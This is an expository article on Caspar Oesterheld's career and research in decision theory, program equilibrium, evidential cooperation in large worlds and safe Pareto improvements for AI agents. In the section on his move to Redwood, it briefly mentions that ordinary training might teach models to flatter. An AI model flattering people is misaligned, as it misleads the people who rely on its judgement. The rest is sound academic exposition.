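# Caspar Oesterheld: career and research

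## Career, institutions and collaborators

Caspar Oesterheld is a researcher in decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose) and AI safety. He is a member of technical staff at Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of powerful AI and how to reduce them. According to his mentor profile at MATS, a fellowship programme for new AI safety researchers, he currently studies conceptual reasoning in AI models, which means reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can check in practice, so that progress depends on argument.

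Most of his published work predates that job and is about cooperation. In 2017 he argued that an agent can have reason to help distant strangers who reason as it does. He has since proved results about programs that read each other's source code, and about ways to change a delegate's instructions without leaving any party worse off.

### Bremen and the Foundational Research Institute

Oesterheld was at the University of Bremen in Germany when the philosophy journal *Synthese* accepted his early paper *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models* (Oesterheld 2015) in August 2015. He announced its publication online on 22 September, according to the list of his forum posts (Oesterheld, *Caspar Oesterheld*). The paper is about preference utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the total satisfaction of everyone's preferences. Economists usually state this view by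 assuming a list of agents, each with a known utility function (a score for every possible outcome). Oesterheld objected that the physical world does not contain such a list.

He therefore worked in a cellular automaton, a world of cells that change state step by step under a fixed rule. He used Bayes' theorem to estimate how likely each possible utility function is to be a given pattern of cells' goal. A function is more likely if it is simple and if someone who wanted to maximise it would probably have chosen that pattern. The pattern's welfare is the probability-weighted average of all the utility functions, and total welfare is the sum over every pattern at every time step.

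Oesterheld acknowledged that the sum can diverge and that the method is not ready for use. The method also depends on a notion of what a rational chooser would do, which he said is hard to formalise because of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory, two rival accounts of rational choice. Much of his later work is about that dispute.

From 2016 to 2018 he was a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, later renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR's *Team* page now lists him as an adviser. The institute was the research arm of the Effective Altruism Foundation and focused mainly on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, especially from advanced AI. In *Our plans for 2019*, the foundation's directors, Torges and Vollmer, linked decision theory to this work through conflict between AI systems. They wanted to know how decision theory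 and AI governance could make interactions between these systems more cooperative.

It was a small operation. The whole foundation, including fundraising and grantmaking, budgeted $925,000 for 2019 and expected to have twelve full-time staff. Oesterheld circulated a draft of his long paper on multiverse-wide cooperation from there in May 2017. Torges and Vollmer counted his journal article "Robust program equilibrium" and his essay on the decision theory of AI systems that seek approval among the notable research of 2018. The essay was a runner-up for a prize in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend.

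### The doctorate and the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab

Oesterheld went on to a doctorate in computer science under Vincent Conitzer, at first at Duke University in North Carolina. Conitzer was a natural supervisor for someone with these interests. He was a professor of economics and philosophy at Duke as well as of computer science, and in 2015 he had published an article on how a bettor could exploit evidential decision theorists. In 2021 he and Oesterheld published a counterpart, "Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists", in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, and Oxford University Press put it on its "Best of Philosophy" list for that year. Their paper on safe Pareto improvements, the changes to delegates' instructions mentioned above, came out at a computer science conference the same year. His page on the conference video site Underline, *Caspar Oesterheld*, still lists Duke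 as his affiliation.

Around 2022 Conitzer left Duke for Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he leads the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). Oesterheld continued his doctorate there and became the lab's assistant director. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, named FOCAL in its *Announcements* as its first major grant, at $500,000. The Center on Emerging Risk Research promised another $3 million. The foundation describes its grant, which runs from 2021 to 2025, as support for setting up the lab. FOCAL also runs workshops, online seminars and visits.

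FOCAL's stated goal is to develop a game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents, with a focus on getting them to cooperate. In October 2023, Oesterheld gave Daniel Filan, host of the AI X-risk Research Podcast, some reasons why AI needs its own game theory. Developers can change an AI's goals or source code, so an AI can make more credible commitments than a person can. Also, a theorist describing human behaviour can stop at "anything could happen", but someone building a learning agent has to choose a learning method and accept the behaviour it produces. He did not think this made the subject easier overall, since new ways to reach good outcomes usually bring more possible outcomes to choose among.

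Oesterheld was mainly thinking of two companies or governments that each build an AI, with the AIs then interacting with partly shared and partly opposed interests. He gave the example of territorial disputes in which governments threaten to use nuclear weapons, and imagined AI making some of the decisions. Filan raised the common objection that if developers build AI that does what its owners want, the owners can ask it to solve the cooperation problems too. Oesterheld agreed with much of this, and expected capable AI to match or beat people at well-specified technical tasks, such as designing better algorithms. But he replied that the problems he usually works on are more conceptual, and that one cannot simply state them to a machine and count on the correct answer.

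### The move to Redwood Research

Oesterheld probably finished his doctorate and moved to Redwood between February and August 2026. Filan's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (February 2026) still introduced him as a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon and assistant director of FOCAL. MATS describes the doctorate as complete, and *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 12 August 2026) gave his affiliation as Redwood. The dates are a little uncertain because descriptions like Filan's can be out of date when they appear. CLR, for example, already lists its summer fellows for 2026 but still describes Oesterheld as a PhD student.

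His subject had already started to change by December 2024, when he released a set of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning. He released a first conceptual reasoning dataset in November 2025. The Conceptual Reasoning Index, which scores language models on such questions, followed in 2026.

Oesterheld gives his reasons for the change in his call for fellows, MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*. He expects AI to do most important work soon, including AI safety research and advising on how to organise society. He thinks companies will train their models to code well in any case, but have less incentive to train them on questions without a checkable answer. Ordinary training could even make models worse at these questions, for instance by teaching them to flatter. Filan raised a similar point as an objection in 2023, but Oesterheld treats it as a reason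 for the change, because if people are going to hand conceptual problems to AI, somebody has to make the AI good at them.

He is still interested in the older subject. The same call mentions a keen interest in making "acausal interactions" go well, where agents cannot causally influence one another and can only reason about what the others will do.

### Collaborators and mentoring

Conitzer is by far his most frequent co-author. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists twelve publications from 2021 to 2025 under *Oesterheld, Caspar*, nine of them with Conitzer. It omits both of the 2021 papers described above.

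Oesterheld had several other collaborators around the lab. He wrote three papers with Emanuel Tewolde, whom the Cooperative AI Foundation describes as Conitzer's doctoral student and a member of FOCAL in *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. Two of the papers are about how hard it is to compute good play when players forget what they once knew, and the third is about symmetries in games. Oesterheld also worked with Vojtech Kovarik on games in which one player can simulate another before acting. The computer science bibliography dblp lists a 2024 follow-up, with Conitzer as third author, on its page *Caspar Oesterheld*.

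Johannes Treutlein was working with Oesterheld by 2021, when they and two others published a paper on agents that must coordinate with partners they have never met. In 2023 Treutlein co-authored two more papers with Oesterheld, one on cooperation between similar agents and one on getting honest forecasts from a predictor whose forecasts affect the outcome.

Emery Cooper's career has been the most similar to Oesterheld's. Cooper was a summer research fellow at CLR in 2020, joined Oesterheld and Treutlein on the forecasting paper, and was first author of a 2025 paper with Oesterheld and Conitzer on programs that simulate each other. Cooper now works at Redwood too and is first author of the announcement of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The announcement's other authors are Chi Nguyen and Alex Kastner of Redwood, and Joe Benton and Ethan Perez of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude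 models. According to MATS, much of Oesterheld's work on conceptual reasoning has been in collaboration with Anthropic.

Oesterheld mentors CLR's summer fellows, and the programme seems to have been a good source of co-authors. Besides Cooper, these include Nathaniel Sauerberg, a 2022 fellow who wrote a 2024 paper with him on commitments and payments in games, and Kastner, a 2024 fellow. CLR's list of fellows does not show their mentors, so it is unclear which of them he supervised. He has also mentored for MATS and for PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, and MATS lists him as an incoming mentor for another programme, Astra.

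Oesterheld meets with each of his MATS fellows individually for one to two hours a week. Much of their work is building datasets, which takes some conceptual reasoning, or testing whether training ideas improve test scores. A few with the right background may study how AI systems reason about decision theory.

### The prisoner's dilemma, Newcomb's problem and two decision theories

Much of Oesterheld's research builds on one small game, the prisoner's dilemma. The version he described to Filan in 2026 has simple numbers. Two players each choose, separately, either to gain 1 for themselves or to give the other player 3. Each cares only about their own total. Giving is called cooperating and taking is called defecting, which produces these payoffs (the first number in each pair is yours):

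| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **You defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

You get 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. The same is true for them, so two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each when they could have had 3.

Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If one of them switches to cooperating, that player's payoff falls from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches to defecting raises their payoff from 3 to 4.

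In a single round with no way to enforce promises, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Repeated play or an enforcement mechanism can make cooperation an equilibrium too, but then there are several equilibria, and which one the players will reach is the problem of equilibrium selection. The choice looks easy in this game because the players' positions are the same, but Oesterheld pointed out to Filan in 2023 that in less symmetric games different equilibria favour different players.

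He used this as a second reply to the idea that aligned AI will take care of cooperation. In a bad equilibrium, every player is already responding as well as possible to the others. Training that makes agents better at responding to their surroundings can therefore produce very capable agents that still get a payoff of 1 each.

The analysis so far treats the other player's choice as unconnected to yours. That assumption fails in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick popularized in 1969. In front of you are a closed box and a transparent box containing $1,000. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. A reliable predictor has already forecast your choice. It put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

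Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Your choice cannot change what is in the closed box. If it is full with probability *q*, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000 × *q* on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, whatever *q* is.

An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news, counting what the act reveals as well as what it causes. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, someone who takes only the closed box can expect $990,000, and someone who takes both boxes can expect $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes only the closed box, and would do so with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

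Defenders of EDT point out that people who follow it get the million. Defenders of CDT answer that the predictor simply rewards irrational people, and they offer a counterexample to EDT. In it, smoking is harmless, but one gene causes both cancer and the urge to smoke. EDT seems to imply that a person who enjoys smoking should give it up, though quitting would not change whether they have the gene. Oesterheld was already writing about such medical cases in a June 2015 forum post.

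The two theories also give different answers in the prisoner's dilemma when the players are alike. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as you with probability *p*. Under EDT, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 1 + 3(1 − *p*), so cooperating is better whenever *p* is above two thirds. Against an exact copy, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1. An agent following CDT again treats the other player's choice as fixed. Defecting then adds 1 whatever the other player does, so the agent defects even against the copy.

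Decision theorists call a situation Newcomb-like when someone has predicted the agent's choice or when similar agents face the same choice. Such situations are hard to find in ordinary life. Oesterheld told Filan in 2026 that it is difficult to tell how similarly even two brothers make decisions, while having two copies of the same computer program is quite normal.

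## Philosophical arguments about decision theory and cooperation

Copied software is one source of Newcomb-like situations. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017), Oesterheld proposed that the parts of the universe too far away for anyone on Earth to affect or observe are a much larger source. He argued that if some of their inhabitants reason as you do, you have a reason to promote what they value. He called this idea multiverse-wide superrationality, and it is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

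### Cooperating across a large universe

The argument starts from a game that Oesterheld adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, who coined the word "superrationality" in 1983. Twenty people each get a letter and must answer C or D without talking to one another. Answering C gives each of the other nineteen $2, and answering D gives the person who answers $5. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by answering D whatever the others do, but everyone gets $38 if they all answer C and only $5 if they all answer D.

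If the other nineteen are exact copies of you, you can only get $38 or $5, so Oesterheld concludes that it is rational to choose C. He then considers less exact copies. A copy who has forgotten one of your childhood memories, or whose letter is in a different typeface, will very probably still choose as you do. Your choices become less correlated as the differences grow, but they stay strongly correlated as long as the differences don't affect anyone's reasoning.

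This reasoning rarely gives people on Earth much reason to cooperate, because they usually have better evidence about what others will do than their own choices. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting these games, who tells you that eighteen of the other nineteen will answer D. After that, your own C is no longer a sign that the others will cooperate. People also meet repeatedly and can reward or punish each other, so they can often cooperate without this reasoning.

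Very distant agents are different because you know almost nothing about what they will do. The second premise is therefore that the universe, or a multiverse, is probably large enough to contain a vast number of intelligent agents, including some who think about these problems as you do. With so many agents, the argument can work even if the correlations are weak. Oesterheld is willing to assume that 99.99% of them don't correlate with you at all. If a billion others do, and your cooperating raises each one's probability of cooperating by one percentage point, you can expect ten million more cooperators.

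In a simplified model, *n* agents with unrelated goals always make the same choice. Each can produce a benefit *b*<sub>own</sub> for its own goals, or a benefit *b*<sub>other</sub> for each of *k* agents picked at random. If they all help others, each agent is picked by each of the *n* helpers with probability *k*/*n*, so it can expect a total benefit of *k* × *b*<sub>other</sub>. Helping others is better whenever this total is more than *b*<sub>own</sub>. When *k* is 1, an agent should help a stranger's goals whenever it can do more for them than for its own.

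Help has to be worth more if the correlation is imperfect. With two agents, you should cooperate if

*b*<sub>other</sub> > *b*<sub>own</sub> / (P(C | C) − P(C | D)),

where P(C | C) is the probability that the other agent cooperates if you do, and P(C | D) is the probability that it cooperates if you defect. If the other agent matches your choice 80% of the time, the help must be worth more than five thirds of what it costs you.

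Cooperation can make sense even when the agents you help can't help you. In one of Oesterheld's examples, people stand in a long line without knowing their positions. Each can take $2 or give $5 to the next person. Nobody can repay the person behind them, so ordinary reciprocity is impossible. But the person behind you is probably in the same situation and will probably choose as you do, so giving is a sign that you will get $5.

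If people learn their positions, cooperation can break down. The first person has nobody behind them, so they keep the $2. The second then has no reason to expect a gift and keeps theirs too, and so on down the line. Pretending to cooperate doesn't work either, because one person's pretending is evidence that the others are pretending too.

### A shared compromise and what it recommends

In real cases the agents have different resources and opportunities, so "cooperate" needs a definition. Oesterheld proposes that all the collaborators should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, each in its own part of the universe. The sum comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, under which a compromise must be equivalent to a weighted sum of the participants' utilities if it ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every participant does.

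The theorem doesn't fix the weights, and even allows putting all the weight on yourself. Oesterheld argues for impartial weights because biased ones waste opportunities. Suppose two agents in symmetrical positions each sometimes choose between *x* for themselves and slightly more than *x* for the other. If both favour themselves, they both take *x* and end up with less than they could have had. He was "moderately confident" that the same is true of all biased compromises, but had no proof.

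It is also unclear what counts as impartial. If everyone's utility is scaled to run from 0 to 1, a millionaire who shares equally with a beggar gets little in return and has no reason to join the compromise. Oesterheld prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain. He admits that this is underspecified, since one still has to decide what to compare the compromise with and how to count agents who contribute more resources.

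His practical advice is fairly modest. Although he describes himself as primarily a utilitarian, he recommends promoting moral pluralism, because the compromise would include many values that a single moral theory leaves out. He also recommends moral reflection, and ordinary cooperation between groups on Earth whose values are common elsewhere. Perhaps most importantly, he recommends making sure that our descendants, including any superintelligent AI, reason well about decision theory, because they will be better than we are at working out what distant agents want.

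### Objections to ECL

A causal decision theorist rejects the argument at the first step because your choice doesn't cause your copy's choice. This view is popular. In the survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20% favoured taking one.

He replies partly by defending EDT against the smoking counterexample. If you decide by applying EDT to what you know about the gene, your decision is only weak evidence of whether you have the urge to smoke, and so of whether you have the gene. He adds that correlations between similar reasoners don't come from something like a gene, and that under some theories you should cooperate with copies but ignore the medical correlations. The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* lists functional decision theory, under which you choose as if for everything that runs the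 same decision procedure, as another route to ECL.

CDT supports a weaker version. If you know that someone will copy you tomorrow, committing today to cooperate causes the copies to cooperate. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, near-copies of you appear constantly, so a CDT agent could have reason to make such a commitment. The commitment would not cover agents who already exist in distant places.

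A harder problem is which agents your choice correlates with. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each agent can take 1 for itself or give 3 to someone else. If your cooperating is evidence that 1,000 agents who share your values will also cooperate, and that 300 agents with other values will help yours, your values lose 1,000 and gain only 900. Adding more agents in the same proportions doesn't help.

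Oesterheld expected many of the correlated agents to have different values, because agents can use the same decision theory to pursue almost any goal. He pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, two writers who take non-causal considerations seriously, have very different values. DiGiovanni (2025) disagrees in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, and sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values. That would undermine the practical case for ECL even if EDT is right and the universe is enormous. How strongly agents correlate with those who have different values seems to be the most important open question about ECL, and nobody can settle it by observing the agents.

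Oesterheld thinks negative correlations, where your cooperation is a sign that others will defect, are possible in principle but unlikely to matter much. If two agents each do the opposite of a third, they do the same as each other, so a large group can have strong positive correlations throughout but not strong negative ones.

Nobody knows what distant agents value. Oesterheld draws evidence from evolution, human cultures and the views of people who already accept this kind of reasoning, and he calls that evidence weak. But he replies that you don't know how common your own values are in the universe, so you can't assume they deserve most of the weight. Some actions, such as making future decision-makers more cooperative, don't require knowing in advance what distant agents value. This is a good reply to someone who would ignore ECL completely, but it leaves only rather general advice.

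Differences between the participants complicate cooperation even when everyone's values are known. For example, two agents might be about to share control of a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Giving their utilities equal weight looks fair before they know the flavour. But if the machine makes vanilla, that agreement gives all the cake to the vanilla lover and leaves the other agent worse off than with no agreement. Oesterheld's solution is for the agents to settle the weights before learning such facts and then stick to them.

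Much of this analysis was informal and assumed perfect correlation. Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) treats ECL more carefully, clarifying the conditions that make it feasible and analysing the gains from trade when agents are uncertain about the facts. On Treutlein's account, ECL could still be an important consideration for altruists, but only under the right conditions.

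Others doubt that ECL should affect anyone's priorities today. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, a post drafted in 2023, argues this, though its author thinks DiGiovanni had made the same case better. CLR's *Overview* of ECL lists work up to 2025, but CLR no longer counts ECL among its research priorities.

### Approval-directed agents

If future AI is to cooperate in this way, its designers need to know which decision theory its behaviour will follow. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) worked this out for an agent that tries only to get the highest score from an overseer, which could be a person or software. This set-up models reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards.

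The overseer scores each action by estimating how good the resulting world is. Decision theory therefore matters both when the agent predicts its score and when the overseer estimates the value of what the agent did. An overseer using EDT estimates E[*U* | *a*], the expected value of the world given that the agent took action *a*. An overseer using CDT estimates E[*U* | do(*a*)], which treats the action as if someone had set it from outside, so that it provides no evidence about its causes.

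Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, and the overseer sees how much money the agent ends up with. The overseer's score then depends on that amount, whichever decision theory the overseer prefers. The agent's choice therefore depends on its own decision theory. As usual, it takes both boxes if it uses causal decision theory (CDT) and one box if it uses evidential decision theory (EDT).

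If the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, the overseer's decision theory determines what the agent does. An overseer using EDT gives a score of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Even an agent using CDT will then take one box, because its choice causes its score. An overseer using CDT always scores taking both boxes 1,000 higher, so even an agent using EDT takes both.

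Oesterheld proved this for both kinds of case using the law of total expectation, which implies that your best guess of a better-informed person's estimate is your own estimate. Once the overseer has seen enough of the outcome, knowing the action gives it no further information, so the two ways of scoring agree and only the agent's theory matters. If the overseer has seen only the action, the agent affects its score only causally, so CDT and EDT agents expect the same scores.

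Designers who want the overseer's decision theory to determine the agent's behavior should therefore have the overseer give scores before it sees the results. These scores will be less accurate, which may slow down learning. An overseer who believes in CDT must also choose between more accurate scores and training the agent to follow CDT. Under both theories, E[*U* | *a*] is the more accurate estimate once the agent has acted, but using it for the score trains the agent to behave like an evidential decision theorist.

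ECL falls under the case where the overseer sees only the action, because the overseer can never observe what distant agents do. The proofs don't quite cover ECL, because ordinary causal diagrams can't represent the logical link between two copies' choices, but Oesterheld expected the results to generalise. The proofs also cover only single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, and he left open which decision theory real learning algorithms follow.

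### Extracting money from causal decision theorists

Causal decision theorists still defend causal decision theory (CDT) even though CDT agents miss out on the million in Newcomb's problem. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) therefore looked for a case in which a CDT agent could decline to play at no loss but pays to play anyway.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe her prediction is 75% accurate. Whichever box the buyer takes therefore has a 25% chance of containing $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average. The seller makes an average profit of 25 cents, and the buyer would do better to decline.

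Under CDT, he should nevertheless buy a box. The contents are already fixed, so he estimates what is in each box without counting his own choice as evidence. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would take box 1 or box 2, and *p*<sub>0</sub> his probability that she predicted neither. Box 1 contains money with probability *p*<sub>0</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>, and box 2 with probability *p*<sub>0</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub>. These add up to 1 + *p*<sub>0</sub>, so at least one of them is a half or more. He therefore expects that box to be worth at least $1.50, and expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying it.

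One reader objected online that a CDT agent would foresee the loss and decline to buy. The agent can foresee the loss, and will regret the purchase as soon as he has made it, but he still buys because under CDT he can't count his choice of a box as evidence that it contains less.

A second version makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

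The seller doesn't need to predict the buyer very well, which matters because a defender of CDT might object that nobody can predict a CDT agent well enough. If she is right 51% of the time about which box the buyer takes, she can still profit by putting slightly more than $2 in the other one. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against people. If the buyer is a computer program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

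The buyer could toss a coin to choose a box, which would defeat the original offer, but the seller can empty the boxes if she sees him do it. Some causal decision theorists add a requirement called ratifiability, which allows only choices that still look best once you know you are making them. None of the three options in the original offer passes this test. Randomising passes it unless the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will randomise.

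Another reply is that people often see things differently at different times, so a disagreement between the buyer's judgments on Monday and Tuesday isn't a serious fault. EDT has similar problems. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an EDT agent would pay beforehand to commit to taking one box, but takes both after seeing what is in them. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the EDT agent learns what is in the boxes before choosing, while nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer could also avoid the certain loss by following whatever plan he would have committed to on Monday, but this doesn't prevent the original bad purchase, which involves only one decision.

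The most promising repair is to drop the assumption that the buyer has one exact probability for each box. He could consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. Since either box might be empty, he would decline both. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is better whatever the prediction was.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT". That seems fair for the orthodox version, but an agent with the repaired theory would still defect against a copy, because defecting is also better whatever the copy does. The argument therefore weakens ECL's main rival but doesn't establish ECL's first step.

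Stuart Armstrong posted an almost identical scenario online. Abram Demski similarly argues in his post *Dutch-Booking CDT* that a CDT agent can face a guaranteed loss if its causal expectations differ from those of EDT. In the post, he acknowledges corresponding with Oesterheld.

### Oesterheld's own view

Oesterheld thinks that one should cooperate with a copy of oneself. In 2017, he found the arguments against causal decision theory much more convincing than those for it. He was less sure what should replace it, and didn't give any single theory a probability of 100%.

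He also argued for "updateless" decision-making, which means following the policy you would have chosen before you learned certain facts. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $4,950 on average. After tails, paying just loses $100, so an ordinary EDT agent refuses, while an updateless agent pays.

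Updateless and functional decision theory are popular among people who reject CDT, but Oesterheld doesn't think either is fully specified for situations with several agents. The 2017 paper already illustrates the difficulty with an example in which three people with different tastes and different amounts of cake can send each other slices. Even if they know that they all reason alike, none of them can infer from sending a particular slice what the others will send.

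## Proved results on cooperation between AI agents

The people sending each other cake all want to cooperate, but they can't tell how the others will choose to do it. Oesterheld expects a similar problem when AIs from different companies or governments meet. He told Filan in 2023 that he worries more about asymmetric games with many possible agreements, each better for someone different, than about games with one clearly good outcome, where an easy way to make binding promises may be all the agents need. People often settle such cases by convention, such as keeping to the right on an American pavement, but AIs that meet for the first time may not have one.

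Oesterheld responds to the idea that aligned AI will take care of cooperation between AI agents by arguing that the problems are conceptual and that very capable agents can still end up in a bad equilibrium. The second argument is the better reply because it holds however good AI becomes at research. It doesn't show that people must do the work themselves, since capable AIs might also find commitments that lead to better outcomes. Much of his mathematical work is about what those commitments could be.

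### Programs that read each other's code

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a charity that publishes the code of the AI managing its donations. The model assumes that everyone can read the code and trust that it is the code that will run.

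The earliest papers on program games all solved the prisoner's dilemma with a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1 instead of 3. But both programs defect if one contains an extra space, or if one states the same rule in reverse, as "defect if the programs differ, otherwise cooperate". Two people who write their programs independently will therefore probably fail to cooperate.

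It seems more natural to run the other program and copy its move, but two programs that do this will simulate each other forever. Oesterheld's "Robust program equilibrium", which came out in a journal in 2019, solves this with a small random element:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, simulate the opponent playing against this program.
3. Make the same move as the simulated opponent.

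When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a probability ε of being the last. The chance of at least *n* simulations is (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the process ends with probability 1. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or nine if ε is 10%. The last program to run cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate and each get 3.

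An opponent that always defects gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3ε. When ε is below two thirds, this is less than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. Defecting only sometimes doesn't help either, because an opponent that cooperates with probability *p* averages (1 − *p*) + 3(ε + (1 − ε)*p*), which is highest at *p* = 1 for the same values of ε. A smaller ε reduces a defector's payoff but makes the simulations take longer.

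This program depends only on what the opponent does, so the spacing and wording of the opponent's code don't matter. It also works against a large neural network that nobody can analyse. That is an advantage over an earlier design by Barasz and colleagues, which cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. Two programs of that earlier design each prove that the other will cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem, but proving anything about a neural network may be impossible in practice. Oesterheld has argued that the two designs also cooperate with each other.

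Filan thought it was sad that Oesterheld's program also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, when it could defect and get a payoff of 4. Oesterheld was less sure, because someone who knows the subject might choose at random between an unconditional cooperator and programs that check how others treat unconditional cooperators. Defecting against unconditional cooperators could then lower its payoff.

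### More players and more equilibria

The 2019 program has trouble with three players. Each program would need to simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more. If ε is below a half, the simulations multiply faster than they stop and may never end. The program also uses only one earlier move, which isn't always enough to determine who defected first.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solved this by controlling the randomness inside the simulations. Each program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, the program moves immediately. Otherwise it removes that number and simulates all the players with the shortened list. The simulations all use the same list, so they all stop at the same number. A program can also look further back by removing more numbers. In effect, the programs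 play a repeated game in simulation, where each round has probability ε of being the last.

If the players share one public list, a folk theorem holds, meaning that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. The programs can sustain any average payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets more than they would if all the others tried to minimize that player's payoff. The proof assumes that the programs use the same list and the same ε. If their values of ε differ slightly, the programs still halt, but they no longer correspond exactly to a repeated game.

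Without a public list of random numbers, each program has to simulate the others using its own. Its simulated results may then differ from what the others actually do and from the results of their simulations. This makes it hard for several players to punish another player together.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. If only one defects, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but one pirate with a lawyer can't stop a defector.

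Suppose the first pirate defects three quarters of the time, using his random numbers so that each of the others detects it with probability at most three quarters. They detect it independently, so both hire a lawyer at most nine sixteenths of the time. The defector averages at least 10.75, more than the 10 he would get by cooperating. He also averages more than 10 if the others punish him by defecting.

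Cooper and colleagues proved that programs that learn about each other only through simulation can't sustain full cooperation in this game without shared randomness. The proof assumes that the programs don't punish an opponent by running forever. Private randomness is enough for a folk theorem in simpler games where each player's move adds fixed amounts to everyone's payoffs, including the prisoner's dilemma. It is still unknown exactly which equilibria simulation can sustain in general.

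Oesterheld told Filan in 2026 that he has very mixed feelings about folk theorems, which game theorists often see as good news, because they allow very bad outcomes as well as good ones. In a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code, for example, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, giving them payoffs of 1.8 and 3.4 respectively. The first player accepts this because the second player's program will always defect if the first submits any other program, leaving the first with 1.

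Readable code could also make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. In practice, developers may not want to reveal all their code. Oesterheld suggested that giving agents less information about each other might reduce the number of equilibria, an idea related to his work on cooperation based on similarity.

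### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach is to improve whatever outcome the players would have reached, without trying to influence which equilibrium they choose. Oesterheld explained this to Filan using the example of an AI that manages your money. Someone who believes you owe them $20 might threaten to get your bank account closed unless the AI pays. You both do worst if they make the threat, the AI refuses, and they carry it out.

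You could promise in advance never to pay someone who threatens your account, but they could promise just as firmly to ignore that. Instead, you can open a dummy account and instruct the AI acting for you to value it as much as you value the real one, and never to give in to threats against the real one. The threatener is no worse off, because the dummy account is an equally good target. If the AI pays, you have lost nothing compared with before, and if it refuses, you lose only an account you don't care about. The threatener must be able to check that you gave the AI these instructions.

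Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) turned this into a general theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. The players hand a game to representatives whose strategic skill they trust. The players can agree to tell the representatives to ignore some options or value outcomes differently. The new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if they never leave any player worse off than the original instructions would have, no matter how the representatives would have played.

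Proving this requires two assumptions. The first is that representatives never choose a strictly dominated option, meaning one that is worse than another option whatever the other players do, and that removing such an option doesn't change how they play. The second is that representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

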